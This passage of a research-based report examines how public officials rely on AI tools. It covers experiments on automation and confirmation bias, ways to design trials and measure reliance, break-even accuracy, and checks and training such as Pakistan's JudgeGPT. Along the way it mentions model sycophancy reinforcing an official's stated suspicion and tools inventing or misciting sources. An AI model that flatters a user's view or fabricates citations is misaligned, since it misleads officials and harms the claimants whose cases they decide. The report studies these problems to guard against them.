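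The timing may explain this. A month earlier the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud. The authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal in their answers, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, since the survey invitation came from a panel with links to the government. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In the scandal, the Dutch data protection authority found discrimination both in the algorithm's selection of cases and in the officials' own investigations, so the survey is not strong evidence of how officials behave at work.

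Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied professional judgment instead of stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended which of two places the officer should go to to help cut them off. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would tend to choose. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars.

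The officers completed 294 scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 when it matched the usual police judgment. When it did not, they rated their trust at 4.7 without an explanation from the system and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

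Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers trust AI when it confirms what they already thought. On average, officers did trust it more in that case, but the difference was modest, and their trust stayed above the middle of the scale even when the AI went against the usual police judgment. This difference may not be a bias. An officer whose judgment is usually good should put more trust in advice that agrees with it, because that advice is more likely to be right. She is biased if she gives her own judgment more weight than its track record justifies, which the experiment could not measure because the scenarios had no known right answer. The same doubt applies to *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), which found that psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's advice on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, when it matched their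 own judgment.

In both Dutch experiments, the advice was a single score or location, not a chatbot's text. The OECD lists selective adherence among the errors that civil servants may make if they use AI to design policy, and says that more research is needed. A chatbot's answer may be easier to read selectively than a score, because it often runs to several paragraphs and contains something to support each side. The suspicious officer, for example, passed over the sentence about occasional gifts.

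Conlon and Schwardmann's data are mildly reassuring. Arguments against a person's leaning were about as strongly associated with the final choice as arguments for it, so people do not seem to have skipped the ones they disliked. But most participants were deciding what to do with a few dollars, while an officer who has already accused a claimant of fraud has much more to lose by changing her mind.

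## Testing staff and tool together before deciding what to allow

The rate at which people follow a machine's mistakes differs so much between experiments that an office can't rely on a figure from any of them and has to test its own staff with the tool it plans to install. Vendors usually offer a score, such as 85% on a set of benefits questions, but that measures the tool working alone. Officials will follow some of its answers and reject others, and the quality of their decisions depends on which. The Los Angeles caseworkers missed about a third of the hard questions even with a flawless chatbot, yet those with the weakest chatbots still did better than colleagues with none.

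Two tools with the same score can also lead to different decisions. Suppose each gets 90 answers in 100 right. One makes its ten mistakes in adding up payments, and the payment system rejects a wrong total at once. The other makes its ten mistakes by applying a rule the government repealed last year, and only someone who remembers the change will notice.

A chatbot's score depends on the mix of questions. The chatbot that Nava built for caseworkers correctly answered 85% of all the multiple-choice questions in the Los Angeles trial, but Gosciak and colleagues estimate that it would have scored 76–82% on the 45-question tests the caseworkers took.

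Public benchmarks don't fill the gap. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They looked for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks that build on one another, like the steps of a real procedure, and that report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all of these criteria, and one that did would still leave out the staff who use the tool. The criteria are demanding, and the team set them without asking whether anyone could feasibly build such a test.

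### Two tasks at the Central Bank of Ireland

Results can differ sharply within a single office. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates insurers. Some answered questions about an insurer's long annual report, and others analysed a large insurance dataset. Everyone first did a shorter task unaided. The researchers then gave a random half of each group a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

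The tool helped with the report. Graders who did not know who had used it gave answers written with the tool an average of 2.21 out of 4, against 1.89 for answers written without it, and the work took 33 minutes instead of 50. On the dataset, people with the tool scored 32.3 out of 40, against 36.5 for those without it, and saved no time. A manager who had seen only the first result might have given the tool to the data analysts as well.

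Both results should be given somewhat less weight. Several questions about the report invited a plain "yes" or "no", which earned at most 1 point out of 4. On two of them, 35% and 25% of unaided answers were a plain "yes" or "no", compared with fewer than 5% of aided ones, so the tool's advantage came partly from longer answers. Staff also chose their own task, and the dataset attracted people who were already good with data and had little to gain. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well reverse the result for the dataset.

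The pattern within the first task is probably more useful to other offices. People with the tool did well when the answer was in one section of the report and poorly when they had to gather it from across the document. An office that tests only simple look-ups would miss the poor results.

### Running a trial

The office starts by collecting tasks from its own recent work and establishing the right answer to each. It can't assume that its past decisions were correct. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, describes a Stanford project with a California court. The court had not rejected any of 100 sampled requests on the grounds the project team examined, but the team found serious defects in six. The team therefore had three law students label each case independently and took the majority view. Even with written guidelines, the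 students' labels on one requirement, about the date of the debtor's last payment, agreed only 85% of the time. If an office's experts can't settle the answer to a task, it should leave that task out of the scoring, because officials would otherwise lose marks for reasonable views.

For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a letter, the office can have two people grade each piece of work against a written scale without knowing who used the tool, as the Irish team did. The instructions should tell staff how much detail earns a good mark. Whoever configures the tool should not see the test tasks. The Stanford team used 20 of its 200 cases for development and kept the other 180 for testing.

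Next the office needs to know how well its staff do without the tool. It can assign some of them at random to work unaided, or ask everyone to answer first and then show them the tool's output. Most researchers use the second method because it shows who changed their mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found it in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. But people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it, as the West Point cadets did. If officials will normally start with the tool's draft, staff in the main trial should too, with a separate group working unaided. A smaller trial in which staff answer first can then show how they respond when the tool disagrees with them.

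For each task, the organisers then prepare one right and one wrong output and randomly choose which one each official sees. This lets them compare how people handle the same task with good and bad advice. Using the tool live would take too long, because a tool that is right 95% of the time averages only two mistakes in 40 tasks.

The wrong outputs should be ones the tool has produced, since invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Finding them takes work, and Gosciak and colleagues found them for only 35 of their 89 questions. They also spread the wrong suggestions evenly through the test so that caseworkers would not see many close together. An office should run the test on closed cases or copies, so that no seeded error reaches a claimant.

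The working conditions in a trial matter as much as the questions. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to work without reference material, but an office's trial should let staff use the manual and record whether they open it. Otherwise the office can't tell officials who checked and were still misled from those who never checked. Staff should also have their usual time. The Stanford team gave participants ten minutes per case, though it estimates that court staff may have as little as four.

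The organisers should compare results by question difficulty, measured by how well the unaided group answers each question. Experts are poor at predicting difficulty. In Los Angeles, two experienced auditors helped sort the questions into easy, medium and hard, but about half of the questions fell into a different group when sorted by the unaided caseworkers' results. To keep luck from exaggerating the differences, the organisers can sort the questions using the answers of half the unaided group and measure unaided accuracy with the other half.

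It is also worth marking the tasks where a detail of the case, such as a claimant's age or disability, changes the answer. Unaided caseworkers got 33% of such questions right, compared with 51% of the others. When the chatbot was wrong, caseworkers got only 7% of such questions right. There were only four of these questions, but they resemble the cases in which a general answer does the most harm.

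Gosciak and colleagues calculated that they needed about 120 people, each answering 45 questions, for an 80% chance of detecting the effects they were interested in. Few offices can spare that many. Several offices that apply the same rules could pool their staff, or one office could settle for a rougher answer. If ten officials each see ten wrong outputs and catch 60 of the 100, the true rate is plausibly between 50% and 70%, and the range is wider if we account for some officials being more careful than others. That is enough to discover that staff miss many errors, but not to choose between two similar tools. The organisers should not invite only volunteers, and they should invite more people than they need, because the Irish trial lost about a quarter of its participants.

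### Measuring appropriate reliance

Two measures of how well people use advice come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both need a first answer, and both count only cases in which the person and the tool disagree and one of them is right. If the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on her own judgment, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that amount to the following:

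relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose 20 officials each do 20 tasks, and the tool's output is right in half of the 400 cases:

| First answer | Tool's output | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
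|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The officials adopted right advice in 48 of the 80 cases where they needed it, so their relative AI reliance is 60%. They kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 84 of 120 cases, so their relative self-reliance is 70%. In the other 36 cases, they gave up a right answer after receiving wrong advice.

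An office has to report both AI reliance and self-reliance, because officials who follow the tool every time score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised people's relative AI reliance and lowered their relative self-reliance. The examples would have looked like an improvement if only AI reliance had been reported. The size of both effects is very uncertain.

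A single combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, so the higher overall rate doesn't show that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

The measures also leave out cases where both the official and the tool were wrong. In the invented trial there were 80 of these, more than half of the 148 wrong final answers. If the staff and the model misread a rule in the same way, both measures can look excellent while claimants keep losing money. The office should count these cases separately.

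Most of the evidence behind the measures comes from people unlike officials. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices at the task. The measures are also designed for cases where a person accepts or rejects a single answer, but a drafted letter may state the right rule and the wrong amount. One solution is to check each claim in a draft, including every date, sum and condition, and count the errors the official left in and the correct statements she took out.

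### How accurate the tool has to be

Staff who rely on a tool appropriately can still make poor decisions, because the quality of their decisions also depends on how often the tool is right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises researchers for conflating reliance with decision quality. The results of a trial make it possible to calculate how accurate a tool must be to do more good than harm.

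Let C be the staff's accuracy without the tool, R their accuracy when its output is right, and W their accuracy when its output is wrong. If the tool is right in a share a of cases, then:

accuracy with the tool = a × R + (1 − a) × W

The tool breaks even when this equals C. Multiplying out gives a × (R − W) + W = C, and therefore:

a = (C − W) ÷ (R − W)

In the invented trial, the officials' first answers were right in 240 of 400 cases, so C is 60%. Their final answers were right in 168 of the 200 cases where the tool's output was right, so R is 84%, and in 84 of the 200 where it was wrong, so W is 42%. The break-even accuracy is 18 ÷ 42, or 43%.

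The same formula works on the Los Angeles results. The last two columns below are a calculation from the data of Gosciak and colleagues, who do not report these figures themselves:

| Questions | Accuracy without the chatbot | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot | Expected accuracy with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 81% | 80% |
| Medium | 54% | 56% | 73% |
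| Hard | 22% | 17% | 62% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered the caseworkers' accuracy by 45 percentage points and a right one raised it by 10, so the chatbot has to be right more than four times for every mistake to improve accuracy overall. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by only 9 points and a right one raised it by 45, because the caseworkers knew few of the answers to begin with.

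The calculation assumes that staff respond to a suggestion in the same way however accurate the tool is overall. The trial supports this over 45 questions, because the chatbot's overall accuracy made almost no difference to caseworkers' answers once the researchers allowed for whether each suggestion was right. The assumption may fail over months if staff stop checking suggestions, which would lower W and raise the break-even point. The calculation also assumes that the tool's everyday mistakes are as persuasive as the hand-picked ones in the trial. They may be less persuasive, which would make the true break-even points lower.

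The figure for easy questions is uncertain. There were only four such questions, and in one of the team's analyses the 10-point gain from a correct suggestion is not statistically significant. If correct suggestions add nothing on easy questions, only a flawless chatbot would break even. Among caseworkers who passed the check for careful reading, the break-even points are 86%, 55% and 16%, so the other two figures hardly change.

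An office needs to compare each break-even point with the tool's accuracy on that kind of question, in the format staff will use. Nava's chatbot was 85% accurate overall in a multiple-choice test and 76% accurate when it had to write out its answers, as it does in daily work. If those rates applied to easy questions, the chatbot would be just above the 81% break-even point in the multiple-choice test but below it in daily work.

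The break-even point is also a very low standard. With a chatbot that is right 17% of the time, caseworkers would get 22% of the hard questions right, the same as without it. Even with one that is right 90% of the time, they would get nearly four in ten wrong. So an office also needs a minimum accuracy it is prepared to defend to claimants. If staff and tool together can't reach it, the question should go to a specialist.

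Finally, the formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the mistakes a tool causes do twice as much harm as the ones it prevents, perhaps because it tends to deny claims wrongly while unaided staff tend to overpay. The break-even point for easy questions then rises from 81% to 90%.

### Deciding which tasks to permit

A trial can't cover every use of a general assistant, so the office also has to judge tasks by their features. It should ask how much harm an error would do, how long it takes to check an output, and whether the official could do the task unaided. For the benefits officer, the answers might look like this:

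| Task | Harm from an error | Checking the output | Could she do it unaided? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a letter whose content she has settled | Low | One careful reading | Yes | Permit |
| Finding the rule on cash gifts | High | Two minutes, if the output cites a paragraph of the manual | Yes, more slowly | Permit if she opens the paragraph |
| Summarising a forty-page file before a decision | High | About an hour | Yes | Permit as a guide to the file, not as a substitute for reading it |
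| Translating a letter from a language she can't read | Moderate to high | Impossible for her | No | Permit for sorting the post, not for deciding a claim |
| Judging whether a claimant is hiding money | Very high | No source to check it against | Only by investigating | Do not permit |

An official who could do the task herself is better placed to notice the tool's errors but has less to gain from using it. An official who couldn't may gain a lot, but her decisions will be little better than the tool's output, so the office has to be satisfied with the tool's own accuracy or arrange for someone else to check the output.

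Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. That is sensible if caseworkers can ask a colleague who knows the rules. But a ban could leave clients with worse answers if overworked caseworkers guess instead, and a trial would show whether it did.

The best candidates are tasks where an answer is slow to find but quick to confirm. An official may need ten minutes to find a date in a bundle of documents but only seconds to confirm it once a tool has highlighted the line.

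### A court review with checkable answers

Reviewing requests for default judgment is a task of this kind. A court gives a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases, so often nobody but the court checks the creditor's papers. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review as many as 30,000 such requests a year, with a few minutes to check each one against about a dozen legal requirements. If they make a mistake, the court can take part of someone's wages for a debt that was too old to enforce.

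Worledge and colleagues audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted default judgment. They found 37 with errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment, four with inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and four with defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. A fair comparison has to include these errors, which people made without AI.

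The team then built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, it retrieves the relevant pages and has a language model pick out quotations and tables. Ordinary software looks for these passages in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the highlighted passages. A reviewer can trust that a quotation is real, but she still has to judge whether it proves the point.

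In the trial, 66 law students were trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. These are their accuracy rates and the assistant's own:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and debt not too old | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
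| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

On average, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and cut their time by about a quarter. It saved the most time where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a single fact. Worledge and colleagues stress that students with the assistant often did better than the assistant alone, but never by more than about two points. Averaged over the seven requirements, both were about 93% accurate, so most of the improvement came from the tool.

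When defects are rare, accuracy overstates how well reviewers detect them. No case in the trial had a defective sworn declaration, so a student who approved every declaration without reading it would have scored 100%. The share of real defects that students caught is more informative. With the assistant, this share rose from 58% to 95% for mismatches in the sum requested, but fell from 75% to 67% for defects concerning the debtor's address and from 82% to 76% for those concerning the balance. Each fall amounts to only one or two cases and could be due to chance. A larger trial, with more defective files and some deliberately wrong recommendations, would show whether the assistant leads reviewers to overlook certain defects.

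The students also differed from court staff. They were new to the work but had a checklist and more time, and even those without the assistant were much more willing to reject a request than the court had been. The assistant might therefore help real staff more than it helped the students. But it might help them less if people with four minutes per case accept its recommendations without opening the highlighted passages. The team plans a year-long study at the court before any permanent installation, partly because a four-hour session can't show whether reviewers come to rely on the assistant too much or too little.

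## Building checks and training into the work

If a trial shows that staff miss too many of the tool's mistakes, the office can change how they work with it. Most checks take time, and none guards equally well against all three errors, so the office should choose checks based on what went wrong in the trial.

### Writing down a view first

An official who is required to write down her own answer before seeing the model's is less likely to adopt the model's without thinking. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several on people making nutrition decisions with an AI's suggestions. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when the suggestions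 only came with explanations, but they often found the most effective versions frustrating.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such methods made automation bias worse. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

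Committing to an answer first also gives little protection to people who don't know the right one. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people recruited online two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o, and only 36% of these first answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When wrong advice then contradicted their answer, people who saw the advice in its ordinary form switched to it 56% of the time.

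Writing down a provisional view guards against automation bias, but it can strengthen confirmation bias in an official who already has a strong suspicion. An officer who has recorded that a claimant is probably hiding income now has a position to defend. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research in which AI advice raised people's certainty more when it agreed with their first judgment. If the officer pastes her provisional view into the prompt, the model's sycophancy adds to the problem.

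Some attachment to a first view is desirable, since forming one would otherwise be useless. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made an estimate, saw the AI's and on average moved about halfway towards it. That is a sensible compromise if the two estimates are equally good, but a poor one if either is much better.

The office can reduce the risk by replacing the verdict in the official's note with the facts and their page numbers, the rule she thinks applies, what she doesn't know and what evidence would change her mind. Writing down what she doesn't know is important because access to AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two experiments in which people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while those who could consult one almost never did. An official who has already written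 "I don't know whether the exemption covers cash" is less likely to forget the question when the AI gives a fluent answer.

A note like this takes perhaps five or ten minutes if she has read the file. Its design is inferred from these experiments, so an office should test it on its own staff before requiring it.

### Opening the sources

Officials' most direct defence against automation bias is to open every source the model cites. This also corrects the illusion that the model knows the rules, because officials see when a citation doesn't support the sentence before it.

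*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources help. The study gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers, half of them wrong, and varied whether an answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, so officials should learn to look for contradictions.

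*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this and similar studies and suggests that the difference arises because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that lets an officer confirm a sum in seconds may therefore help, but three paragraphs of plausible legal reasoning probably won't.

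Source links only help if people open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on sources. In their own experiment, people were more confident in their answers when sources were present. The office therefore needs a rule that someone opens each source, finds the passage and notes where it is. Looking up court decisions and legislation in the office's own database is safer than following the tool's link, because the tool may have invented the source or linked to an old version. With an assistant that displays exact passages, like the one in the Stanford court project, checking each passage takes seconds.

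This check won't reveal omissions, because the model chose the sources. To find them, the official has to go through the file or the manual and check whether each important item appears in the answer.

### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

The easiest measure to add is an on-screen warning that the tool can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, ChatGPT's standard warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the falsehoods they read.

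Bo and colleagues got a better result from a sentence that told people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. They compared it with two other measures. One highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the other gave the model's argument but left people to work out which answer it supported. These are the results for the LSAT questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

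| How people saw the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people follow less wrong advice and less right advice, although the falls for right advice could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two, and it took almost no extra time. But it did not significantly improve it in a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each person saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. The participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the reminder can only have made them think harder.

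People who saw the highlighting also became more confident after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A word's probability is a poor guide for an official, because a model may split the probability between two synonyms but assign a high probability to a false date.

A rating from other models may be more useful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a score averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the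 others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The doctors got both aids together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light is more likely to have worked, since a general accuracy figure does not indicate which answers are wrong. In an office where most advice is right, the light would usually be green, and officials might stop checking green answers. If all the models share an out-of-date version of a rule, the light will be green for a wrong answer.

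Warnings work better when they are specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Users surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague, repeated warnings and preferred direct instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", but the warnings people prefer may not be the ones that make them check. An office that has run a trial can write an even more useful warning: "This tool often misses exemptions for one-off gifts. Open the section on exemptions before you count a gift as income."

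### Asking without giving a view away

These measures do little about confirmation bias, which may have shaped the request before there was any output to check. The simplest remedy is for officials to leave their suspicions out of the prompt, for example by asking "Which gifts count as income under this scheme, and what are the exceptions?" rather than "That's undeclared income, isn't it?"

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases, presented either as a single question or as a conversation with a simulated patient. Conversation alone changed each model's accuracy by at most six percentage points, but the accuracy of all six fell markedly when the simulated patient had biased beliefs. No real patients took part, and benefits officers may reveal their beliefs less openly than the simulated patients did.

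The official can also ask for the best case against her view. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) describes how Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge, asks her AI tools for contrary views, or tells them to ask her questions that might reveal her bias before they answer. She worries that an answer about employment discrimination may lean towards employers because the large law firms that defend them publish more. This is one judge's practice, and nobody has measured its effect on her decisions.

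As the number puzzle suggested, contradiction from a chatbot is a poor substitute for evidence chosen without regard to the user's view. An official can get closer to such evidence by asking for the strongest argument for each side in separate new conversations, with identical wording apart from the side. This way she reveals no preference, and if the model says each side is likely to win, she knows that its verdict is worthless. This takes one more request and a second answer to read. She could still read the two answers selectively, and wording the requests better can't prevent that.

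### A second reader

A colleague who has seen neither the model's output nor the first official's conclusion can catch all three errors, because the model's fluent answer and the suspicion behind the official's prompt have not influenced her. She reads the source material and answers the decisive question herself before the two compare answers.

A second reader helps much more when the two readers miss errors independently. Suppose each misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reader starts from the same persuasive draft and tends to miss the same errors, close to 40% may get past both. Real readers fall somewhere in between, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In Skitka's flying experiment, pairs who watched the same computer aid made no fewer errors than people working alone.

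There is little direct evidence on second readers who have not seen an AI draft, and using them means doing part of the work twice. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which decisions took longer when a colleague's second opinion often disagreed with the AI. Disagreement also does not always reveal an error. When two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared pairs of court opinions for the JudgeGPT trial, they agreed on which was better only 73% of the time.

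Most offices will therefore have to reserve second readers for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes that software choose which cases a person checks. In its design for medication instructions, the software compares the model's text with structured records and sends the text to a person if, for example, the dose does not match or a safety warning is missing. The design has not been tested on users. A benefits office could check sums and dates this way, but software that compares figures would miss a misapplied rule, and staff might wrongly assume an unflagged letter is correct.

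### What training changed in Pakistan's courts

All these checks depend on officials knowing how and why to use them. The largest test of training comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. About half of the country's trial judges, 1,559 in all, volunteered for courses at the national judicial academy, and the researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

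| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Targeted: how to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | Generic: technology and law |
| 182 | No | Generic: technology and law |

JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searched 129,235 court opinions and statutes and gave the model the ten best-matching passages. It cited these passages in footnotes that the judge could open. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the output against legal sources.

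Judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with generic training. After 40 weeks they had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50. They also used a larger share of their prompts to improve and summarise text, and a smaller share to ask open legal questions. The course had warned them that such questions are especially likely to produce hallucinations when not tied to a particular law or precedent. This result is useful to any office because a judge can compare an edited paragraph with her own original, while an answer to an open question may take an hour to verify.

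But in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked the AI to do something close to judging, such as assessing what the right decision would be or writing reasons with little input from them.

The trial's most publicised result is that courts resolved more cases. In the first round, in spring 2024, about 20% of judges in the median district received targeted training. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have with no trained judges, a rise of 6.3% on the average of about 29,200. Judges did not report working longer hours.

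That effect is surprisingly large. If it came only from the trained judges' own cases, each would have resolved nearly a third more, or about 36 extra cases a month given the trial average of 115. Yet trained judges sent the tool only about 20 prompts a month. They may have passed on what they had learned to colleagues. Or districts with many volunteers may already have been improving, since volunteers were randomly assigned to different training but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. The researchers found that the districts were similar beforehand and that the result held up in several statistical checks, so some gain is likely, but its size is less certain than the random assignment suggests.

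Mehmood and colleagues' trial did not measure how often judges accepted wrong output, which is the most important figure for assessing officials' reliance on AI. They sorted the prompts by task but did not report how many answers were wrong, how many footnotes judges opened or how many errors ended up in judgments. The targeted course may have made judges more careful, but it also made them use the tool far more, which gave them more chances to be misled.

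Mehmood and colleagues offer appeal rates as indirect evidence that quality did not suffer. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4, for each rise of 20 percentage points in the share of trained judges. This fall is under 1% and is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. Even a clear fall would be weak evidence of correct decisions, because fewer than 2% of resolved cases lead to an appeal of the kind counted here. Someone who loses because a judge misapplied a rule may have no lawyer to notice the error and no money to appeal. AI may also make a wrong judgment more readable, which could persuade the loser not to appeal.

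The mix of cases can also lower the appeal rate. An average district has about 565 appeals a year. If its judges used the time they save to clear 1,848 simple cases that nobody appeals, and decided all the others as before, the rate would drop from 19.4 to 18.2 per 1,000 without any decision improving. That drop is several times larger than the actual one, so the published figures are compatible even with an increase in appeals among the harder cases. The best evidence would be how often higher courts overturn the decisions, which may take years to emerge.

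The judges' written opinions add a little reassurance. A language model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the courses. It rated the later one better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training, against 42% for the control group. Lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time. But the judges had submitted these opinions as part of their courses, and the model compared clarity, facts and reasoning as they appear on the page, so the comparison would not reliably show whether a judge had misdescribed a real precedent.

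The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that today's models would produce larger gains because they hallucinate less than GPT-4. That is plausible for gains in speed, but judges who rarely find an error may also check fewer footnotes.

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than the group whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm from the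 faulty advice, but the training did not prevent it.

Much of the other evidence for training is weaker. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reports that after a 20-hour course, average processing times fell by 18% in one Brazilian government unit and by 50% in a second. In the second unit, every AI-assisted draft also had to pass a three-step human review. Gomes designed and taught the course and managed both units, and there was no comparison group. The first unit's report says nobody reported AI-related problems, which could mean that there were none or that nobody noticed them.

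An office's course should therefore use the tool that staff will have and cover the mistakes it made in the office's trial. Staff can practise on closed cases with planted errors and see at once which ones they missed, feedback they rarely get in daily work. The Pakistani results also suggest teaching staff which tasks they shouldn't use the tool for.

### A draft order from request to signature

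These checks can fit into a single task. In a hypothetical case, a supplier sues a café over an unpaid invoice, and the café asks the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the time limit for suing has passed. In many places, a written acknowledgement of a debt restarts that time limit, and page 31 of the file contains an email in which the café's owner apologises and promises to pay. A clerk has to draft an order for the judge.

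1. **The clerk reads the file and writes a note.** On half a page she lists the key dates with page numbers, the rule she expects to apply and her open question, which is whether the email counts as an acknowledgement. If she already leans one way, she adds what would change her mind. She saves the note before opening the tool.

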